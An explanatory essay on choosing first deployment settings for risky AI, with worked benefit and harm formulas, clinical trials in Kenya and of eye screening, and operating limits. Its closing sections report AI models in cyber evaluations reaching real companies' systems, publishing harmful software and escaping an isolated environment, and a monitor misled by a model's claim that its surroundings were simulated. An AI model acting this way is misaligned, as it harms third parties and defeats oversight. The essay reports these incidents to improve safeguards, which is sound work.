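# Choosing where to deploy risky AI first

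## What a first deployment setting is and why the choice matters

A first deployment setting, or first setting, is the place, users, task and limits for an AI system's first use with real consequences. Before then, a developer can test the system on stored cases, in simulation or with paid testers, without anyone's health or money depending on its answers. Where to begin is a marketing question for most software, but for a system that could do serious harm, such as one that prescribes drugs or breaks into computers, the choice also determines who benefits first and who bears the early errors, and shapes much of what the developer will learn.

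More testing does not remove the need to choose a first setting, because some faults appear only when real people use the system, and the setting determines who those people are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI written for policymakers, scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. The survey cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their test scores hardly changed.

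### The five features of a setting

Defining a deployment setting takes more than naming a city or an industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that established risk standards require a description of the intended use, the likely users, the operating conditions and the boundaries of the system at the outset. Five features cover most of these requirements, and an AI that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis can illustrate them.

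- **Place.** A rural clinic without a radiologist, or a city hospital with six.
- **Users.** A nurse who has to take the output on trust, or a specialist who would spot a bad reading.
- **Task authority.** What the system may do without a person's agreement. It might only sort films by urgency, or it might send patients home.
- **Operating limits.** The stated conditions under which it may run: adults only, say, and one make of X-ray machine.
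- **Fallback.** What people turn to when the system fails. At the hospital that is a colleague down the corridor. At the clinic it may be a courier and a two-day wait.

Changing any one of these creates a different setting, even if the software stays the same. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The harm can also vary within a sector. A missed shadow on an X-ray does little harm if a radiologist looks at every film that afternoon, but a good deal of harm if an infectious patient goes home to a family of eight.

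The limits are harder to write for general-purpose models, because users can ask them for almost anything. Decision-makers therefore have to list foreseeable misuses as well as the intended use. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not do this systematically.

### Hazard, exposure and baseline

Comparing settings takes three more terms, and a portable electric heater will do to explain them.

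A hazard is a way the thing can cause harm, together with how likely that is and how bad it would be. For example, the heater can tip over and set the curtains alight. ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, defines a hazard more narrowly as a "potential source of harm" and lists probability and severity separately, according to training slides from the FDA, the US medical regulator. The narrower definition is useful because the same hazard can have quite different probabilities in different rooms.

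Exposure is the people and systems that a failure or misuse could reach, bystanders included, and how long it could go on before someone stops it. In a detached cabin the heater exposes whoever is inside. In a block of flats it exposes neighbours who never bought a heater, and a smoke alarm cuts the time the fire has to spread. Disaster planners, who have used the idea for a long time, put it in a formula that PreventionWeb's *Exposure* sets out:

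$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}$$

Vulnerability is whatever makes the exposed people less able to withstand the event, such as being unable to get out of bed. Risk is the product of the terms, so a heater burning in an empty concrete yard, where exposure is zero, poses no risk.

The planners' definition of exposure fits software imperfectly. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), the United Nations definition, counts the people or assets in a hazard-prone area, but an AI system's reach may extend beyond any one area. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points instead to a system's access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions, meaning what it is authorized to do. An AI that sits in one small office but can send email and run code on outside machines exposes everyone it can reach through those channels. Also,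 when many products run on the same model, a fault in that model can appear in all of them at once.

The baseline is what people in the setting would have without the AI or, in this example, without the heater. Suppose the heater starts a fire in one home in 10,000 each winter, and an open coal grate starts a fire in five. Installing 10,000 heaters in homes that would otherwise burn coal results in four fewer fires each winter. Installing them in homes with good central heating results in roughly one more fire and adds very little warmth, although the heater is equally hazardous in both cases.

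Baseline and fallback are easy to confuse because they are usually identical on the first day, but they diverge over time. A household that bricks up its fireplace after buying the heater has a worse fallback than its old baseline, and so does a clinic that lets its contract with a distant radiologist lapse.

### Benefit against exposure

Benefit over the baseline and exposure can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

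| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | An AI that warns clinicians of possible errors in Kenyan primary-care clinics | Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of a model with strong hacking skills to defenders of widely used software |
| **Low benefit** | An AI that handles acne care in a Utah pilot | An AI that helps decide which treatments Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, will approve in six states |

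The low benefit rating in the bottom row is open to dispute. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes the Utah programme as a test of whether the technology can expand access to care. A teenager with bad acne who can't get to a dermatologist might not call the benefit low, though it is low compared with treating tuberculosis.

In the Medicare pilot, it is hard to decide whose benefit to count. The pilot aims to cut wasteful procedures, so any gain goes first to public funds, while patients bear the risk. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition. Medicare refused one part of his planned procedure three times, and he learned only at the third refusal that an AI had made the decision. One case cannot establish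 how often the system errs, but this one shows that patients can be part of a first deployment setting without knowing it.

The best first setting offers high benefit with low exposure. Often no such setting exists, or nobody will pay for deployment there, so people have developed two strategies.

One approach is to look for a high-need niche, meaning a small, bounded setting where the baseline is so poor that even an imperfect system may help. A tool that is right most of the time can be a large improvement for people who would otherwise have no doctor, and its mistakes affect few people because the setting is small. Supporters of this approach add that a developer who asks people to bear early errors should offer them something they badly need.

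The other is the easy market, a setting that a developer chooses because customers will pay, the rules allow it and the technical task is simple, regardless of how much people need the system. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, started on the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix. A simple task means fewer errors from the start. Revenue pays for engineers, including those who work on safety, and heavy use reveals faults that a tiny pilot would take years to find. Paying customers can also stop using the system, which people in desperate need often can't do.

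Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the first deployment. Sceptics of starting in the easy market expect the developer to stay there and never serve the people in need, while sceptics of starting in the niche expect the developer to run out of money or learn things that don't apply elsewhere.

### Why the first choice tends to last

The choice of first setting matters because its influence tends to last. The developer tunes the system on records from its first users and comes to know their cases best. Designers build the screens, alarms and hand-offs around those users' working day. Regulators write rules to suit the first use, and later applicants shape their products to fit the rules. The early record also affects public trust. In MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs of the British inquiry wrote that people want medical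 AI introduced responsibly and equitably, and that trust "must be earned". A bad first year could well reduce trust in later systems, including those with a different design.

Nuclear power is the classic case. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 2009), an economic history first printed in 1990, asked why light-water reactors dominate the market despite a reputation as inferior to their rivals. The explanation is increasing returns. Each reactor built makes the next one of that type cheaper and better understood, so an early lead tends to grow even if the leading design is not the best. Light water got its lead through early adoption and heavy development, much of it for the US Navy's submarines. A first setting with very particular needs thus helped fix the design of power stations on land.

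The parallel with AI is only partial, because a reactor takes many years to build, while a developer can retrain a model in months. The code is probably the easiest part of an AI deployment to change. Contracts, staffing, regulations and habits change about as fast as they always have.

The historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem, called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still steer it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing, and they become evident only as firms build it into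 products, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may act wrongly if they act early and may leave society unprotected if they wait. AI makes the dilemma worse because the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to skip them. Several apply directly to first settings. Collingridge defined control cost as the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. When nobody knows that cost in advance, it is better to choose options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if they are abandoned. Many small units leave more room to change course than a few large ones. A good early decision is also insensitive to error,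 meaning people can discover and correct a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly.

A small, reversible first setting meets most of these conditions. A clinic that keeps its courier and its distant radiologist while it tries the AI can stop using the AI at any time. This approach has two weak points. First, effects that appear only at scale, such as a whole profession getting out of practice, will not show up in one clinic, so a small start only partly resolves the dilemma. Second, Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he gave no guidance on how to identify them or make their influence count.

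### Who chooses

Three parties usually determine where a risky AI system is first deployed. The developer decides where to offer it. A host institution, such as a hospital, city or benefits agency, decides whether to run it there. A regulator decides whether the law allows the deployment, or waives the law for a trial.

The developer wants revenue, data and a success to show before a rival has one. If it tests for longer, it can lose market share to a less cautious competitor, and many of the possible harms would fall on third parties, whose losses don't appear in its accounts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, describes the problem as one in which safety benefits everyone while the developer that slows down for it bears the burden.

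Host institutions know the local baseline far better than any developer, and they will have to handle the complaints. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves it to the deploying organisation to choose the safeguards and judge whether they are good enough to deploy, because the same failure can justify very different controls in different places. But the host sees less of the system's workings, since developers withhold much of what they know about training data and internal tests. The host also has a budget to manage, and a tool that saves it money may do nothing for the people it serves.

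Regulators are responsible for public safety, and often for attracting industry as well. They may also disagree with each other. For example, Utah's government approved an AI that renews prescriptions, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it learned of the agreement only afterwards.

The list omits patients, passengers and bystanders. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and put most of the responsibility on general-purpose developers and governance bodies. These ratings are opinions, but a similar gap between those who decide and those who get hurt exists in aviation, where passengers do not certify aircraft. Binding standards, enforcement and liability make aviation's decision-makers accountable for harm to passengers. For AI, such arrangements are new or absent.

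The order of work is much the same whoever decides. The decider first estimates the benefit over the baseline, because without one there is no reason to expose anybody to risk. The next step is to estimate the harm to the people who could be affected and check that the limits meant to protect them work. The decider can then use both estimates to compare settings numerically, with waiting as one of the options, and choose between a niche and an easy market. The setting must also produce results that someone can measure and apply elsewhere, and be hard enough to teach something without being reckless. If the main danger is misuse, the decider chooses the first users instead of a place. The decider then considers who can fairly be asked to go first and, before anyone switches the system on, sets the terms for widening its use or stopping it.

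## Estimate the benefit over what people have now

The benefit of a first setting is how much better off people are than at the baseline, added up over everyone the system reaches:

$$\text{benefit} = N \times (O_{\text{AI}} - O_{\text{base}}) \times A$$

*N* is the number of people reached, *O*<sub>AI</sub> is the rate of good outcomes with the AI, and *O*<sub>base</sub> is the rate without it. *A* is the share of people who can act on the result, for instance by travelling to a hospital or paying for a drug.

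Suppose a rural clinic takes chest X-rays of 2,000 people a year. The nurse correctly identifies 40 cases of tuberculosis per 1,000 people with an AI that reads the films, and 25 without it. Half of the people diagnosed can get treatment. The benefit of the AI is therefore 2,000 × 0.015 × 0.5, or 15 more people treated each year. Citing the 80 cases found each year with the AI would overstate the benefit, because the nurse would find 50 without it and only half of the people diagnosed can get treatment.

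For a bad outcome, such as death, the subtraction is reversed. If a study measured the health of everyone in the AI group, including people who could not act on the result, the difference already reflects *A*. *A* should then be 1, because applying it twice would understate the benefit.

### Where estimates go wrong

An AI tool may reach far fewer people than have the disease. US regulators authorised the first AI product for diabetic eye screening in 2018, but fewer than 5% of diabetic patients in the country had AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023, according to an analysis cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. Bad photographs further reduce the number who benefit. Between 29% and 58% of the images were too poor to grade in three of the six studies of AI eye screening reviewed in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening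 with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026).

An evaluator can overestimate the difference in outcomes by setting the baseline too low. They may compare the AI with no care at all when people actually have a slow doctor, or use a national average for a clinic that is well above it. They can also overestimate the difference by using process measures instead of health outcomes. Process measures record what staff did, such as how many errors they made or how many examinations they completed, while health outcomes record what happened to the patient. Process measures are attractive because they are quicker and cheaper to collect and usually show larger changes.

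Many estimates of benefit leave out the share of people who can act on their results. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of economic models, found that most either assumed that patients attend follow-up equally often with and without AI or left attendance out. The reviewers think this may understate the AI's advantage, since patients seem more likely to attend after AI screening. But a model that leaves out attendance also counts the benefits of treatment for people who never attended, whether AI or a human did the grading. It can therefore understate the AI's advantage over human graders and still overstate the health gain from screening.

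### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI looks like it could add a lot to primary care in Kenya. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, and clinical officers with a three-year diploma handle much of the work. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where the officers use a tool called AI Consult. The tool sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they type and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal but have to acknowledge a red one.

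Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box noting his raised heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The researchers, mostly from Penda and OpenAI, projected that the tool would prevent treatment errors in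 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A randomised trial followed, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases.

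Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. These raw figures slightly favour the clinics' usual care, but they partly reflect differences between clinics, because one large clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no effect.

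The process measures did improve. Officers with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and similarly higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

### Why fewer errors need not mean healthier patients

The two Penda studies are more consistent than they first appear. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply that reviewers found a treatment error in roughly half of visits without the AI, but only about 2% of the trial's control patients had a treatment failure. Even allowing for the different definitions, most errors evidently do not lead to a failure detectable within two weeks.

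Part of the reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. A child who gets a needless antibiotic for a cold has received poor care, but will probably recover within days. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly where many illnesses pass without treatment.

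It also matters that the reviewers judged records, because software that prompts clinicians to complete their notes will improve the notes even if the patient gets the same treatment. There is some evidence of this in the trial, where Agweyu and colleagues found no difference between the groups in correct antibiotic use, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

Advice can also go unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. Patients do not always follow through either. In both groups, only 5% to 6% of those whom officers classed as at risk of diabetes had a test for it.

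Untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years, but the trial recorded results for only 14 days. The AI may therefore have benefits that the trial couldn't record, but a decision-maker shouldn't include them in the estimate as if someone had measured them.

Finally, Penda was hard to improve because it had already made many of the easy gains before AI Consult arrived. In 2019 and 2020 it installed simple decision trees, without AI, that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might help more in a clinic with fewer resources. It might, but such a clinic may lack the electronic records the tool requires, and decision trees might provide much of the benefit there too.

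### What the trial could have detected

A result of "no significant difference" means little until one knows how large a difference the study could have found. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is approximately

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of patients in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *p* at 0.02 and *n* at about 4,850, δ comes to 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. The AI would have had to cut failures from 2% to about 1.2%.

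Clustering also raises δ. Patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar outcomes, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different officers. The trial's planners allowed for this by assuming that they needed 1.5 times as many patients, which raises δ by a factor of the square root of 1.5, to about one percentage point. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a pop-up box.

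The trial's central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. By the same formula, a trial would need about 37,000 patients to reliably detect a fall of that size. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, which is enough to detect a fall of roughly 2.5 failures per 1,000.

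Penda's projections imply about 400,000 visits a year. In the benefit formula, *A* is 1 because the trial measured outcomes whether or not anyone acted on the advice. With these numbers, the formula gives an estimate of 2,000 fewer treatment failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. This is a much more modest claim than 29,000 visits without a treatment error, and it is the one to weigh against possible harm.

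The tool could still be well worth having. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, so if the central estimate is right, Penda would pay around $8 in model fees for each failure it prevents. Software, training and supervision would add to that cost.

### Eye screening, where the gain is access

AI Consult is meant to improve a consultation that would take place anyway. Other systems provide a service that many people would otherwise go without, and screening for diabetic retinopathy is the best-studied example. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. The baseline is poor because many patients don't go for the eye examination. When the US FDA authorised the first autonomous screening device in April 2018, the agency's Malvina Eydelman said that about half of diabetic patients did not see their eye doctor every year (Clinical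 Lab Products).

The device, IDx-DR, was the first to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care office photograph the retina, and the software analyzes the image. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), it returns one of two results: more than mild disease, so the patient should be referred to a specialist, or negative, so the patient should be screened again in 12 months. In the main trial of 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. A screening that misses about one case in eight is far better than no examination, but it may be worse than a yearly exam by a good specialist.

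*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, that directly tested the gain in access. At two diabetes clinics in Baltimore, the researchers recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. All 81 patients in the AI group completed a five-to-ten-minute examination during their clinic visit. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider, with a handout and a scripted explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, 18 of the 82 control patients included in the analysis (22%) had completed an examination.

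The effect is large, partly because of the trial's design. Patients in the AI group were examined in the clinic on the day they enrolled, so they had hardly any chance to miss the examination. Screening is normally due once a year, but the trial counted control patients who went in the eighth month as not screened. The device was also not authorised for patients under 22, and a retina specialist checked every image as a precaution.

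### From a positive result to treatment

An eye exam protects sight only if treatment follows. In ACCESS, 25 patients in the AI group had a positive result, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but the groups differ because the 25 had just learned that they might have an eye disease, while the control patients had received no result.

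When all patients are counted, about as many people saw an eye care provider in the AI group (16 of 81, after a positive result) as in the control group (18 of 82, after a plain referral). Those in the AI group were more likely to need the visit, since none of the 18 control patients had the disease. Based on the specialist's review of the images, about 10 of the 25 positive results were correct and 15 were false alarms.

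The newest randomised evidence comes from a trial in Tanzania that enrolled 2,378 people at screening programmes across 24 hospitals. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, 35.9% of patients who needed a specialist saw one within eight weeks after AI screening, against 18.2% after standard screening. Those who went waited 10.9 days on average after AI screening and 36.9 days after standard screening. AI screening nearly doubled attendance, but almost two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist still had not seen one within eight weeks.

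Speed probably explains much of the gain. Patients in the AI group received their result and counselling in person straight away, while the others got a phone call weeks later. An earlier trial in Rwanda, one of the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, isolated this effect by using AI to decide who needed referral in both groups and varying only the wait for the result. Attendance was 51.5% after an immediate result and 39.6% after a delay of three to five days. A human grader on site could achieve the same, if the clinic had one.

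Across all six studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend follow-up after AI screening. The gains were largest where the baseline was worst. Clinics where about 20% of patients had attended gained around 40 percentage points, while most of those with an established human-graded service gained 12 to 19. This supports looking for places with a poor baseline, but Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty. The results varied widely, and some clinics added reminder messages or scheduling calls, which would probably have raised attendance without AI.

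Gil, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening*, followed patients at one clinic all the way to treatment:

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Took part in AI screening | 256 |
| Got a definite result | 245 |
| Screened positive | 76 |
| Had a confirming examination at the same institution | 34 |
| Needed treatment | 4 |

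Some of the other 42 patients with a positive result may have seen an outside doctor, which the researchers could not track. Still, a press release could feature either the 256 or the 4, and only the 4 is close to a health benefit. It is not the gain over the baseline, because the study had no comparison group and a doctor might have found some of the four anyway.

Nobody has yet measured how much eyesight AI screening saves. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) estimates it with a model. In the model, 1,535 people per 100,000 lost vision over five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with examinations by eye care providers. AI screening therefore prevented vision loss for 90 people per 100,000, or fewer than one in 1,000, which is a much smaller difference than the 78-point difference in completed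 examinations in ACCESS.

It matters who benefits, as well as how many people do. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 adults in the Johns Hopkins system and found that AI screening was associated with more visits to eye specialists by African-American patients, who have tended to miss screening and to have worse disease by the time they are seen. They call the analysis exploratory and warn that even perfect screening will not improve outcomes across a population unless patients can get treatment (quoted in The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*).

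### Measuring the baseline before launch

A host institution can measure most of the formula's inputs before it turns on the AI, and it has to do so then, because the AI will change the baseline once it is running.

1. Define the population the setting is meant to serve, including people who never come in. A clinic's records cover only those who do.
2. Choose one health outcome and a date by which to measure it. Then list the steps that lead to it, such as photographed, readable, positive, seen and treated, and count how many people reach each one now.
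3. Record the results for long enough to cover normal swings, such as a malaria season. Phone patients instead of waiting for them to return, since those who do badly may go elsewhere.
4. Price the improvements that need no AI, such as reminders, checklists or same-day results from a person. If the host would adopt one of them anyway, it belongs in the baseline.
5. Calculate the smallest gain that the site could detect, using the failure rate just measured. If that is larger than any gain the AI could plausibly produce, recruit more sites, or use process measures and describe the health benefit as unproven.
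6. Keep a comparison group after launch, at random if possible. If every clinician gets the AI on the same Monday, nobody will be able to separate its effect from that of a mild winter or a new head nurse.

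## Estimate who could be harmed, and check that the limits hold

A benefit estimate counts the people a system should help. A harm estimate has to count everyone a failure could reach, which is often a different and larger group. A delivery van serves the 200 households on its route, but it can hit anyone on the road. For each way the system could fail, the expected harm is roughly

$$\text{expected harm} = R \times p \times S \times T$$

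*R* is the number of people or systems the failure could reach, *p* is the probability that it harms any one of them on a given day, *S* is the severity of each harm, and *T* is the number of days until someone finds the failure and stops it. *R* and *T* measure the exposure, while *p* and *S* describe the hazard. Each term needs an answer before launch:

1. **Who could the failure reach?** Follow the system's connections as well as its list of users.
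2. **How likely is it to harm each of them?** Take the rate from the most similar setting with good records. If the plausible range is wide, calculate the harm at both ends.
3. **How bad would each harm be?** Use one unit throughout, such as days of illness or dollars. Put fatal and trivial failures on separate lines, because their average describes neither.
4. **How long would it go on?** Include the time to notice the failure, to switch the system off and to tell the people affected, who can't protect themselves until they know.

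### A rare flaw with 100,000 users

Suppose a doctor writes 20 prescriptions a day and gets the dose wrong in one out of 50. After 30 days the local pharmacist notices the pattern and calls the doctor. By then the doctor has written 12 prescriptions with the wrong dose (20 × 0.02 × 30).

Now suppose 100,000 patients use an app to check their dose once a day, and a flaw causes a wrong dose in one check out of 10,000. If the flaw also lasts 30 days, the app gives 100,000 × 0.0001 × 30, or 300, wrong doses. The app's error rate is 200 times lower than the doctor's, but it gives 25 times as many wrong doses because it reaches 5,000 times as many people. If the developer found and fixed the flaw within a day, the app would give only 10 wrong doses, fewer than the doctor.

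In practice the app's flaw would probably last longer than the doctor's bad habit. All 12 of the doctor's errors reach the same pharmacist. If the app's users are spread over 1,000 pharmacies, the average pharmacy gets 0.3 errors a month, and each one looks like a patient's mistake. Nobody sees the pattern unless someone collects reports from all the pharmacies.

The estimate of harm, like the estimate of benefit, depends on what would have happened without the app. It would take 5,000 such doctors to write 100,000 prescriptions a day, and in 30 days they would write 60,000 wrong doses. Replacing them with the app would be much safer even with the flaw, so the example does not show that doctors are safer than software. But if the patients would otherwise have followed a correct label on the bottle, all 300 of the app's errors are extra harm.

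### What the formula misses

The formula gives the same weight to a user and a bystander, although only the user chose the system and gains from it. A pedestrian, for example, has not agreed to share the road with a driverless car. Calculating *R* separately for people who agreed to take part and people who did not would keep a large benefit to the first group from hiding a harm to the second. Deliberate misuse needs its own analysis because it adds victims whom an attacker picks.

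The estimate should also list irreversible harm separately. Depending on the units, a thousand delayed appointments can add up to the same total as one death, but a clinic can rebook the appointments. Similarly, if an AI deletes a company's records, the company may be able to restore them from a backup, but if it copies customers' private details to an outside machine, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

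A common failure, in which one flaw affects every copy of a system at once, changes how harm is spread over time, even if the average stays the same. Take 1,000 clinics that each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and more than 20 fail less than once in 500 years. If they all depend on one model with a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that disables every copy, the average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 clinics fail together about once a century and none fail in the other years.

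The clinics have a 90% chance of going ten years without that happening, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety when every copy is the same. When all the copies share a fault, though, a single correction can repair them all. When Waymo recalled its fleet of driverless taxis over a software fault, it could fix the cars with an update.

Finally, the same error does more harm to people with no fallback. A patient who gets an odd answer from an app may be able to ring a doctor, but if an automated system stops someone's welfare payment, they may have nothing to live on during the appeal. The harm is worse when the same failure hits many sites at once, because the neighbouring clinic that would normally take the extra patients may be down too. So a fallback should not run on the same model as the system it backs up.

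### How operating limits reduce exposure

Each operating limit lowers particular terms in the formula, and each can fail in its own way.

| Limit | What it reduces | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence, a digital boundary on a map | The number of people reachable | The map is out of date, or the vehicle misjudges its position | Send the vehicle towards the boundary with a safety driver on board |
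| Speed cap | Severity, and the chance of a crash | A software update resets the cap | Command a higher speed on a closed track |
| List of permitted drugs | Severity | An excluded drug gets through under a brand name | Request every excluded drug under all its names |
| Closed network | The number of people and systems reachable | Someone leaves a connection open | Try to reach an outside address from inside |

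A speed cap is especially effective because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter and gives the vehicle more time to stop. A drug list doesn't change the error rate, but it excludes the drugs for which an error would be most dangerous.

Limits also reduce the benefits. A geofence that keeps a delivery drone away from a crowded district protects the people there, but it also prevents them from getting deliveries. The host should use the same limits in the benefit estimate as in the harm estimate. An easy mistake is to calculate the benefit for the whole city but the harm only for the small area inside the fence.

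Every entry in the second column depends on the limit working, and a written limit is only a hypothesis about what the system can reach until someone has tested it.

### Test settings that turned out to be connected

Some of the best evidence that such hypotheses can be wrong comes from AI developers' own tests. A developer may test how well a model can hack by giving it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The companies in the exercise are fictional and the network is supposed to be closed, so *R* should be zero.

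In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises had left a connection open without either of them knowing.

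The six runs affected three organisations. One was a company that by chance had the same name as the fictional target, and the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of its live data. In another case, a model published harmful software in a public code library, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that had no part in the exercise. At that rate, it would have run on 360 systems in a day, although the rate might well have dropped, since automatic scanners were among the first to install it.

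In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved four different models, but the same partner built all the exercises. So a common failure can lie in the setup around a model, and switching to another model will not remove it.

Other developers have also had incidents caused by outside partners. Digital Trends reported that an OpenAI model broke into a real website because an outside lab had mistakenly connected it to the internet. In a different kind of incident, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of a properly isolated test environment. Inspecting the connections might have prevented the first incident but not the second.

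### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking. It started its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on July 27. But the earliest incident dated from April, so nearly all of *T* was the time it took to notice, which a good emergency switch does not shorten.

Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed its own break-out. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic's first search missed the records of the January incident, and it found them only in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

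Occasional checks of the records would probably not have helped much. With six such runs in 141,006, a person who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Someone who tried to load an outside web page from the test machine would probably have discovered the open connection within a minute. Live monitoring could also have helped, because the runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, leaving plenty of time to step in.

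However, a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the records of the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case of the published software, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. It is safer for at least one monitor to check what the system did, such as which outside addresses it contacted, without relying on the system's explanation.

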